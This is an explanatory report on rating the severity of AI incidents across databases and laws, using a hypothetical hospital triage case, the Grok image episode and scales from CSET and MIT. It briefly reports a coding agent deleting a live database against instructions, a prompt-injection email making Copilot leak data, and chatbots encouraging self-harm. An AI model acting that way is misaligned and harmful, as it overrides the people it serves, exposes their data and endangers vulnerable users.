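# Rating the severity of AI incidents consistently across reporters and jurisdictions

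## What a severity rating is and who gives one

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Some schemes also count events that nearly led to harm. A severity rating is a judgement of how bad such an event was, expressed as a step on an ordered scale that might run from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Editors of public databases make these judgements, as do companies, regulators and, increasingly, language models that read news reports. They have different purposes and information, and nobody has aligned their scales. The same event can therefore get a high rating from one, a low rating from another, and no entry from a third.

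In September 2026, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, the front page of a public archive, listed a small case that illustrates the whole problem of rating severity. An Australian patient had agreed to let an AI scribe transcribe her appointment with a urologist. The scribe falsely recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms, which caused her a good deal of distress.

The event here is the false entry. The harm category is the kind of harm it did, which might be psychological harm, damage to her reputation, or both. The severity level is how bad the harm was within its category. A threshold is the point at which an event gains a label or somebody has to report it. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a low threshold. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a documented adverse consequence "that matters beyond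 the bare fact of malfunction". The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher threshold for a "serious incident", and a false line in a medical record that upset somebody probably falls short of it. Two people could agree on what happened to this patient and how much it hurt her, and still disagree about whether it was an "incident" that anyone had to report.

### What an ordered scale can say

Severity scales are ordinal, meaning that their levels have an order but no defined distances between them. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may be far larger than the step from 2 to 3. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) defends ordinal scales on the grounds that numerical scores for incidents are often missing and sources assign them inconsistently. Labels such as "minor" and "severe" at least let people rank events without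 inventing distances.

The level numbers are only names for ordered steps, so ordinary arithmetic doesn't work on them. Suppose company A has two incidents at level 3, and company B has one at level 1 and one at level 4. A's average is 3 and B's is 2.5, so A looks worse. If the five levels are renamed 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100, which keeps their order, A's average is still 3 but B's becomes 5.5, so B looks worse even though the incidents are the same. The share of incidents at the fourth level or higher is the same under both sets of names (none of A's, half of B's). Sums depend on the names just as averages do, so two level-2 incidents do not make a level-4 one.

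Severity ratings are even less comparable across harm categories. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each incident separately for physical harm, financial loss, privacy and other harms, using the same level names in every category. Mylius (2025), who built the original tool, does not claim in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the levels are equivalent, so a 4 for financial loss can't be assumed to be as severe as a 4 for physical harm. Giving the whole incident a single severity requires a further rule, such as "take the worst category", and choosing that rule is a value judgement that the data can't settle. The tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which Giudici and colleagues analysed, has ten harm categories, each with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. That makes 30 ratings to combine per incident, or 44,940 for 1,498 incidents.

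### Three uses of a rating

People use severity ratings to decide what to handle first, to work out whether a legal duty applies, and to produce statistics. These uses place different demands on a scale, as two events from 2025 illustrate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of failures of AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools), includes both. In June, researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. Nobody documented any harm to a customer. In July, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

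Somebody deciding what to handle first would worry about the Copilot flaw, because an attacker might use it on many customers tomorrow. Ratings for this purpose have to be given before the facts are in, and they lean towards what could happen. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine version, in which a company's monitoring raises alerts, staff weed out false alarms, and a severity level routes each remaining alert to the right response process. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, is more drastic. It would escalate some events immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little time to step in. These events include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a developer's loss of control over its system. When ratings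 are used this way, a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed incident, so ratings drift upwards.

A legal duty to report incidents needs a yes-or-no test that a company's lawyers and a regulator can both check afterwards. Such a test favours harm that has already happened and treats all incidents below the threshold alike. The EU definition lists outcomes such as death or serious harm to health, so the Copilot demonstration, which had no documented victim, would hardly count. California's rules do cover some events that only raise the risk of catastrophe. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) criticises the EU wording for excluding many harms that would be serious by common sense.

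The law's reporting deadlines can also be mistaken for a ranking of severity. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Act gives two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days for most other cases. The deadlines presumably follow how fast the authorities need to step in, and they do not rank a disruption above a death. Yet the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, describes a similar range of 2 to 15 days for signatories of the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI as "depending on the severity of the incident".

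Statistics need raters who wait for the facts, use the low levels as carefully as the high ones, and interpret each level the same way for years. A count of realised harm includes Replit's deleted database but not Copilot's flaw, and Kumar and colleagues code them that way. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* is an example of statistical use. It sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. If raters become a little stricter from one year to the next, the number of incidents rated severe will rise even if the incidents themselves are no worse. Even with perfectly consistent raters, Mengesha and colleagues warn, a raw count reflects a mix of how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often that use does harm.

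A severity rating therefore reflects the purpose it was made for. A company's alert levels would make poor statistics, and a file of legally reportable events contains almost no information about minor harm.

### The databases and where their records come from

The rater is the person or program that assigns a severity level. The reporter is whoever supplied the account of the event, such as a journalist, victim, company or official. A rater who did not see the event can rate only the reporter's account of it.

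The AIID is the oldest source for much of this work. It grew out of a spreadsheet in 2018, and by May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, which anyone may submit and humans review (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Most of the reports are news stories. Editors group reports about the same event under one numbered incident, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026. The editors record allegations of harm and near harm without ruling on whether they are true, and they do not give every incident a severity level. The database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

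The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and takes its records entirely from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The OECD says about 1,000 groups a day go in, but on the same page it gives two different figures for the incidents and hazards identified, about 10 a day and about 30 a day.

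AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, its repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now an open resource independent of government and industry. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so a public dispute over an opaque system can qualify. Members of the public can submit cases, which AIAAIC checks against its user guide. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) puts the total at more than 2,200 incidents, all of which the media had covered.

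The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes 1,600 incidents from the AIID, rather than collecting its own, and uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause and severity. The severity scale now has 13 harm categories with five levels each. The Initiative warns that the lowest level, "Negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If the tracker and the AIID both seem to show that some kind of harm is rare, that counts as only one piece of evidence, because they use the same reports.

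All four databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Mengesha and colleagues find that such databases are weighted towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English and include little slow or diffuse harm. Atherton, who edits the AIID, told Booth for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) that journalists cover only some incidents and that only some of those stories reach the database.

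### Four kinds of rater

Human editors bring judgement and a written rulebook. The AIID guide by Atherton and McGregor tells them to prefer primary documents, such as court filings or a company's own disclosure, while remembering that an institution can be authoritative about what it did and still protect itself on the question of blame. Press reports are more independent, but may rest on partial access or anonymous sources. What editors lack is time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives that as the reason for using language models, since human review becomes impractical as reports pile up. (Human experts disagree with each other too: the two in its pilot study reached only "fair" agreement on severity.)

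Language models rate incidents quickly, but the wording of news reports can influence their ratings. In AIM, a model fills in the severity field when an event enters the monitor, using the top three articles from different outlets. The monitor adds new articles to the event for only four days. If doctors find a month later that an injury is permanent, the rating will already have been assigned, and the OECD says that late articles are likely to end up as a separate event. In the 2025 version of the MIT tracker, one request to the model extracted the harms from the reports, and a second rated their severity without the reporters' commentary, which Mylius had found to cause errors.

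Companies know the most about their own systems because they hold the logs and see failures that never reach the news. They still depend partly on people to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Companies also have the most to lose from a high rating. McGregor's slides describe a "duality of safety data and product liability", meaning that the records engineers need to fix a product are also evidence for anyone suing over it. Some of what companies tell governments never gets a rating. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body of leading AI developers, treats formal incident reporting as separate from voluntary sharing, in which a developer might brief an agency informally on an emerging threat.

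Regulators have legal powers, but under a reporting law the company usually decides first whether an event crosses the threshold. If it wrongly decides that an event does not, the regulator may never hear of it. Regulators' conclusions are also hard to compare with anyone else's. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to pool them or make them public.

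### One hospital, three accounts

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI triage tool, software that ranks waiting patients by urgency. Over six weeks the tool ranks 40 patients too low. Nurses notice 38 of the errors and move those patients up. The other two patients wait too long, and one suffers a lasting injury while the other comes to no harm.

A journalist who hears of this, most likely from the injured patient's family, could write that a hospital's AI misjudged 40 patients and left one with permanent damage. The tool's provider could say that staff corrected 38 of the 40 errors before they affected care, and that it is investigating one injury. A regulator working from the AI Act would look for the outcomes the Act lists and find one candidate, the injured patient. The other 39 may appear in the regulator's file as background or not at all.

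None of the three accounts is false. The journalist's account gives the scale of the failure, and a language model that reads three similar articles may well consider the 40 errors along with the one injury. The provider's account is mostly about a check that worked, but it could also include the number of patients the tool ranked in those six weeks, which the others probably lack. Forty errors among 400 patients would mean a much less reliable tool than forty among 40,000, though the injury is equally severe in both cases.

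The 38 corrected cases are the hardest to classify. Under the AIID guide, near harm requires that something outside the system prevented the outcome, and a built-in safeguard usually doesn't count. But the guide also allows an "AI system" to include human operators and the workflow around the software. If the nurses just happened to be alert, they count as an outside intervention, and the hospital had 38 cases of near harm. If the hospital installed the tool expecting a nurse to check every ranking, one could reasonably argue that the nurses were part of the system and that the 38 cases don't need to be recorded.

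## Deciding what counts as one incident

Before anyone can rate the hospital's 40 triage errors, someone has to decide how many incidents they make up. Suppose a rater uses a five-level scale and gives the one lasting injury a 4 and an error without harm a 1. The figures then depend heavily on how the rater groups the errors into incidents.

| What the rater treats as one incident | Records | Levels | Share at level 4 or higher |
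|---|---|---|---|
| The whole six weeks | 1 | one 4 | 100% |
| Each patient who waited too long | 2 | one 4, one 1 | 50% |
| Each wrong ranking | 40 | one 4, thirty-nine 1s | 2.5% |

A provider that wanted its tool to look safe could report all 40 errors separately and point out that 97.5% of them were trivial, though it would then have to explain why it had 40 incidents. Merging errors into one incident can also raise the severity level. If all 40 patients had waited an extra hour in pain, each wait might be rated 2, but a rater considering them together could reasonably choose a 3.

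### Duplicates and repeats

The AIID keeps one record per event and adds later lawsuits and official inquiries to it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. When a regulator later investigates the obstruction, the editor adds the notice to the existing record.

Human editors and an automated monitor can count the same episode differently. From late December 2025, users of the social platform X asked Grok, the xAI chatbot built into it, to alter photographs of real people into sexual images, which Grok then posted in public replies. The AI Incident Database's editors put the episode into one record, *Incident 1329*, with 28 reports attached, including The Guardian's *Elon Musk's Grok AI generates images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026). The OECD's automated monitor has at least nine records of it. The earliest, *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global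 Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026), is dated 3 January. The latest, *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026), is dated 10 February and is partly about the reaction. The monitor has a four-day limit on adding articles, which is presumably why it kept creating new events over the six weeks the story ran.

Two of the nine entries have the same date, 23 January, and the same estimate of 3 million images. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) lists reputational harm, while OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) does not. Duplicates can therefore inflate the incident count and give one event two different sets of harm categories.

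New events of the same kind as a known incident, which the AIID calls variants, need a separate rule. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, defined a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known one. The database then held slightly over 400 incidents, and they expected generative models to make the number rise almost vertically. They wanted to collect the inputs that had led to harm so that developers could test against them. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 ends at incident number 1,361, after 108 additions. Growth is faster but far from vertical, and it probably depends more on how many records editors can write than on how often chatbots misbehave.

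The current guide requires only "substantially similar" causes and harms. If nobody knows which system was involved, editors should normally link the two records as related and not call either a variant. They may also open a full new record when merging would hide a difference in place, actor or official response.

Under these rules, the hospital case gets one record, or perhaps two, because the six weeks are a bounded episode with one tool in one setting. The injured patient could have her own linked record, since her case has its own date, victim and consequence. Forty records would go against the guide's instruction to editors not to create a separate entry for every post, image or transaction. If the same tool made the same kind of error at a second hospital, with the same result, that would be a clear variant.

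### When an incident begins and ends

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents to find those that were hard to handle under the editing rules. Dates were often a problem. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of tax fraud, it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process. The end of the harm is also unclear, because the authorities took many of the children into foster care. Editors could also record each family's case as a separate incident or cover them all in one record, and Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between the two approaches.

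By default, AIID editors use the date of the harmful event, or of the first harm in an ongoing episode. They use the date of a lawsuit or news story only when they can't establish a better one. The hospital record would therefore take the date of the first harmful delay. An editor who saw the six weeks as one bounded series might instead choose the date of the first wrong ranking, which could move the incident into a different year's statistics if the two dates fell on either side of New Year.

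European banks have more precise instructions, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major computer failures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident lasts from the moment it occurs until the firm resolves it. A firm that doesn't know when the incident began counts from detection, or from the first trace in its logs if it learns that the incident began earlier. This works for an outage, which ends when service returns, but a lasting injury has no such endpoint. A hospital would do better to record when the fault ended and describe the injury separately.

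Paeth and colleagues note that a long incident may involve several versions of a system. If the provider updated the triage tool in week three and the later errors had a different cause, the six weeks contain two incidents, and only one includes the injury.

### How sure one must be that the AI contributed

Editors of the AI Incident Database apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only or main cause. The database also hosts a harm taxonomy with a stricter test, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On the database's form for this taxonomy, annotators judge whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome, and they may answer "maybe" when they are unsure.

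Suppose the emergency department was so full on the night of the injury that the patient would have waited just as long under the old paper system. The AI then fails the but-for test, and her injury no longer counts as an AI incident. That leaves one patient who waited without harm and 38 errors that nurses caught. The rating falls from 4 to 1, or the record disappears, only because the department was full that night.

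It may be impossible to establish that fact. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that an editor lacks but somebody else has, such as a company's logs, from information that nobody can recover because the logs were incomplete or destroyed. They say the question of causation may have no attainable answer, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI. Even mandatory reporting would not fill such gaps.

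The extent of the harm can also be uncertain, because press reports may not establish how many people a system harmed or exposed. Severity is hardest to rate when nobody can directly observe the harm, and annotators struggle to tell whether it occurred or only might have. CSET refined its definitions and examples over several rounds, which reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it, partly because their cultural and personal experience affects their judgement.

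The most useful remedy in the paper is to record uncertainty in a separate field. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which classifies the causes of AIID incidents, marks each finding as "known" or "potential" and keeps the supporting text and the annotator's reasoning, so another editor can upgrade or downgrade the finding. For the hospital, "level 4, AI contribution potential" is better than a compromise level 3, because a reader who sees only the 3 can't tell a severe injury that the AI may have caused from a moderate one that it certainly caused. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, only 188 of the AIID's 750 or more incidents had this classification.

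### Records that stand for thousands of harms

Some reports do not describe a single event. Paeth and colleagues point to an AIID record about a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Such reports often lack the technical details an editor would need to separate the crashes, so the database has one entry covering many deaths.

Mengesha and colleagues measured how much the choice of what counts as one incident can distort a trend. They searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. A language model matched the records and estimated how many harms each one represented. It found two matching records for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025, together representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

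Six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which chatbots gave dangerous answers, so they may have had no victim. The other three were composites, which combine many cases or describe a general pattern. One drew on a warning from the American Psychological Association, one on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and one on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The OpenAI statement and the persona assessment account for almost all of the jump.

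The same team used the OECD monitor's filters to find US incidents involving chatbots or generated content that led to death, injury or psychological harm, then removed composites and duplicates by hand.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID records that match | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms those AIID records stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 times |
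| OECD records that match | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| OECD cases without composites and duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

These data could be used to show either a threefold or a fifty-thousandfold rise. The cleaned-up count of three cases is the easiest to defend as a count of incidents, but it is a poor measure of total harm because conversations like these seldom reach the news unless somebody is physically hurt. A composite record needs its own label, and the estimated number of people harmed belongs in a separate field. Determining whether chatbots became more dangerous per conversation would also require data on use.

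### Harms that are small one by one

The harms from the Grok images were individually modest but extremely numerous. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated just over 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

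Other counts measure different things. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that 2% of a sample of 20,000 Grok images showed people who looked under 18, sexualised or not. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. That figure can't cover the same images as the nonprofit's estimate of 3 million in 11 days, which averages more than 11,000 an hour. The nonprofit's estimate covers sexualised images, but one of the OECD records calls all 3 million non-consensual, which is a stronger claim.

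Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate a 2 or 3 out of 5, and all the images together a 4 or 5, although the episode did not reach 4 in any one harm category when they applied the scale's descriptions strictly. Severity levels can't be added together, so the rater has to assess the merged episode as a whole, asking how many people it hurt, how many of them were children and how long it went on.

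ChatGPT is a harder case because there is no episode to merge. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies OpenAI's percentages to roughly 800 million weekly users. That gives about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and 1.2 million with signs of emotional dependence. The groups overlap, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million.

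These numbers are easy to misuse. Gomez and colleagues give 500,000 as the approximate number of users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, but that figure covers only psychosis and mania, and the suicidal group is about twice as large. More importantly, a sign of crisis is not evidence that ChatGPT caused harm. Many of these people may have been in crisis before they opened the app, and the conversation may have helped some of them. Under the AIID's current guide, an aggregate figure without identifiable events would normally count as an "issue", the database's term for a risk of harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

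### Adding up related incidents

DORA requires firms to add up small failures. A failure counts as major if it affects critical services and either involves a serious enough intrusion or crosses at least two of several other thresholds. One threshold is crossed when a failure affects more than 10% of a service's clients or more than 100,000 of them, and another when an important service is down for more than two hours. Failures that fall short individually still count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, share an apparent root cause and meet the test collectively. All but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month. The European Commission reasons that recurring failures with a common cause can reveal significant weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

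Suppose a bank with a million customers has a payment app that fails for 70 minutes in March and again in May because of the same bug. Each time, 60,000 customers can't pay. Neither outage crosses the reporting threshold for customers affected or for duration. If the outages affected different customers and are counted as one incident, the totals are 120,000 people and 140 minutes. Those totals cross both thresholds, so the bank has to report.

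The hospital's errors would easily meet the first two conditions, since all 40 occurred within six weeks and apparently had one cause. Whether they meet the third depends on whether one counts wrong rankings or affected patients. DORA counts clients who lost the service or whom the incident adversely affected, and at most two patients fit that description.

The rule adds up failures only within a single firm, which matters for AI because one provider may supply hundreds of hospitals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) lets a supplier file one report for several client firms, but only if each has already classified the incident as major. Small harms spread across many firms can therefore still go unreported. Gomez and colleagues find that AI laws provide even less, since California's SB 53 has no provision for adding up incidents and the EU AI Act mentions harm spreading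 at scale without setting out how to detect the pattern.

### Dating and revising a rating

In early January 2026, the public evidence about Grok consisted largely of reports about particular images. The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million images came out on 22 January. A rater who gave the incident a severity of 3 on 3 January and 4 on 23 January could have been right both times, but without dates the two ratings look like a disagreement.

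Under DORA, a firm files an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. It updates earlier entries in each report and may use estimates until it has accurate data. It can downgrade a major incident only if it concludes that the incident never met the criteria, so fixing the fault doesn't lower the classification. The same principle suits severity ratings generally. New facts about the harm should change the level, but a good response afterwards should not. For example, the hospital patient's incident should be rated again if doctors discover that her "lasting" injury has healed, but not because the provider apologised and repaired the tool.

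When later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved in an incident, AIID editors may reclassify the record or remove it from the collection. They may also add records years after the event. The roundup that ended in January 2026, for example, included a new record of an event from 2020.

Trends in severity ratings are hard to interpret because older incidents have had more time to accumulate reported victims, court findings and corrections. A difference between last month's ratings and those from 2023 partly reflects how long the facts have had to come out. A fairer comparison would use each incident's rating at the same age, such as 90 days after the first report, which requires the database to keep old ratings and their dates when it adds new ones.

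## Rating harm on the scales used by incident databases

The earlier examples rated the hospital patient's lasting injury a 4 on an imaginary five-level scale, but its rating would mostly be different on the real scales. A rater using the oldest of them could call the injury either "moderate" or "severe". The scheme that replaced it doesn't grade injuries. On the scale that now covers the most records, the injury would probably be a 2 out of 5.

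### CSET's 2021 scale

In 2021, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote a taxonomy, *CSETv0*, for the AI Incident Database. It has a single field for overall severity, and its definitions combine harm to people with harm to almost everything else.

| Level | Harm to people | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None mentioned | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied |
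| Minor | None mentioned | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths | Material effects on financial, property, social or political interests, or on civil liberties |
| Severe | A small number of people gravely injured or killed | Significant disruption of the same interests, at least at regional or national scale |
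| Critical | Many people killed | Serious disruption at national or global scale |

The definition of every level from "minor" upwards also covers harm that nearly occurred. A self-driving bus that almost killed forty people would get the same level as one that did kill them. A separate field recorded whether the harm had happened, so in principle users could exclude near misses. But the annotators entered "harm caused" for 41 incidents, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear" for 44, which leaves users unable to tell, for almost half the collection, whether the severity level describes actual harm or a near miss.

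CSET applied this taxonomy to 100 incidents, rating 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marking 16 as unclear. At most one incident was therefore rated critical, and at most seven were rated severe or critical. The annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents, so at least one fatal incident must have been rated below severe or marked unclear, even though "moderate" explicitly excludes deaths.

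The wording also left much to the annotator's judgment. Disruption at national scale can be either severe or critical, depending on whether it was "significant" or "serious". The definitions give no threshold between a "small number" of deaths and "many".

For the hospital, a rater would start with the injured patient. She survived, so the level is at least moderate, or severe if the rater thinks a lasting injury is a grave one. The rater would then consider the 38 patients whose rankings the nurses corrected. Each of them was arguably "nearly injured", which is also moderate, and if one had symptoms of a heart attack, that patient was almost killed and the level is severe. The case could therefore be severe even if nobody had been hurt. Near misses affect the ratings even more when the case is split into separate records. In the earlier example, 2.5% of the forty separately recorded incidents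 were at level 4 or higher, but a rater who counted every wrong ranking as a near death would put all forty there.

### Why CSET stopped grading severity

The annotators spent about a year on those 100 incidents, and CSET then built a different taxonomy. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) reports that annotators identified death more consistently than any other harm and disagreed much more often about intangible harms. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball, so viewers missed the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress and therefore harm.

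The 2023 taxonomy separates tangible harm, which a third party could observe and verify (a broken arm, lost income), from intangible harm such as discrimination or loss of trust. For tangible harm, annotators record whether it happened, nearly happened or could plausibly happen later. In Hoffmann and Frase's example, a self-driving car's AI fails to recognise a red light. This is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and an issue if the junction is empty. The field's name, "tangible harm level", is easy to misread because the levels measure how close the harm came to happening, not how severe it was.

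CSET's annotators didn't make even that distinction for intangible harm, because news reports rarely contain enough detail. They recorded only whether the incident involved harmful content, different treatment because of a protected characteristic, or a violation of rights or democratic norms.

Hoffmann and Frase left the severity of harm and how widely it spreads to future work, noting that research on how to measure both was still under way, particularly for intangible harm. They don't give an explicit reason for dropping the old levels. The most likely reason seems to be disagreement between annotators, because what they kept is mostly information that two people reading the same news story can check. The new fields include the number of people killed and injured, and the AI Incident Database instructs annotators to count every reported injury alike, so a lost limb and a scraped elbow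 each count as one injury.

An incident counts as AI harm only if it has four elements: someone or something affected, harm or the risk of it, a direct link between that harm or risk and a system's behaviour, and a system that is AI. These requirements exclude many incidents. Of the 15 annotated incidents in health and social work, only 7 meet the full definition, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*.

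The hospital case might well fail the last test, because CSET's definition of AI excludes rule-based and statistical algorithms. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a formula for estimating kidney function, which underestimated the risk to Black patients for decades and probably affected the care of tens of thousands. That harm doesn't count because the formula isn't AI under CSET's definition. If the hospital's triage tool adds up points for age, pulse and blood pressure, the hospital case would be excluded for the same reason.

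If the tool uses machine learning, the record would show a harm event with no deaths and one injury. CSET's definition of a near miss requires that randomness, luck or an "atypical intervention" prevented the harm. The case of the patient who waited too long but came to no harm probably qualifies because of luck. A nurse's routine check of every ranking isn't an atypical intervention, so the 38 corrected errors may count only as issues. A rater who knew that the tool tended to underrate older patients could also record different treatment, but CSET requires clear evidence of it. None of these entries gives a severity level, and the injury count would be the same if the one injury had been a bruise from a fall in the waiting room.

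### The MIT tracker's five levels

Mylius wanted a severity scale for the MIT AI Incident Tracker because the MIT taxonomy it already used classifies risks and has no categories for deaths, financial loss or property damage. He based the new scale on CSET's harm categories and added measurable criteria. The scale first ran from 0 to 10, but in June 2025 the tracker's team cut it to five levels, rewrote ambiguous definitions, and reclassified every incident up to number 1,116 so that old and new ratings would be consistent (AI Incident Tracker, 2025).

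The clearest numerical criteria come from a related project. For a survey of more than 270 experts, the MIT AI Risk Initiative adapted the CSET framework and Mylius's scale. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for the US standards agency NIST, gives the result:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Intangible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Minimal |
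| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Limited in scope, or reversible |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or lasting |
| 4 Severe | Large-scale loss of life, under 1 million deaths | $100 million to $100 billion | Systemic or irreversible |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Civilisational |

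MIT FutureTech, which published the survey results, had each expert divide 100 points among the five levels for every risk, according to how likely each level of harm was between 2025 and 2030. A scale for such forecasts has to include the end of civilisation. When the same scale is used to rate past incidents, the top levels are mostly unused, and incidents of very different severity share the lower ones. Everything between a concussion and permanent paralysis is probably level 2, and one death is the same level as 99.

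The tracker's cut-offs resemble the survey's in places, but they may not all be the same. In the export that Giudici and colleagues analysed, incident 3, the Boeing 737 Max crashes, has a 4 for direct physical harm. The crashes killed 346 people, which fits the survey's band for a 4. An incident that harmed warehouse workers has a 2. But ten incidents have a 5 for direct financial loss, and it is hard to believe that each of them directly cost somebody $100 billion, the survey's threshold for that rating. Either the tracker's cut-off for a financial 5 is far lower than the survey's, or the language model overrated most of the ten.

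The survey criteria also show why Mylius warns against assuming that a level means the same in two categories. Level 3 begins at one death or $1 million, and level 4 at 100 deaths or $100 million, so treating the categories as equivalent would value a death at $1 million at both levels. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which would value a death at $100,000. Nobody at MIT proposed these values, which result from equating two scales whose bands widen at different rates.

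### How the tracker produces its ratings

The two-step pipeline of 2025 used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In the first step, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and classified the risk. In the second, it received only the list of harms. The pipeline stored a short justification for every decision so that a person could trace a strange rating to its source. From June 2025 it also flagged ambiguities and alternative readings of an incident. Arcola AI now builds and runs the pipeline.

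Rating from a list keeps a reporter's indignation out of the score, but the score can't account for anything the first step misses. If a news story mentions in its last paragraph that the injured patient can no longer work, and the model leaves this off the list, there will be no evidence for the financial rating.

Ten of the 13 harm categories come from the original scale. Five of those cover material harm: injury or death, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover privacy, democratic norms, civil and human rights, differential treatment, and toxic or malicious content. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse were added later.

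In the June 2026 export, each of the original ten categories has three ratings. Giudici and colleagues describe direct severity as harm the incident itself caused, indirect severity as secondary harm or harm caused through something else, and inferred severity as any further harm the incident's description suggests. The distinction matters most for financial loss. Their index of how far a category's ratings lean towards the top of the scale is 0.31 for financial loss on the direct ratings and 0.37 on the inferred ones, the highest inferred figure of the ten categories. Press reports of a fraud often omit the sum, so the model presumably has to estimate it.

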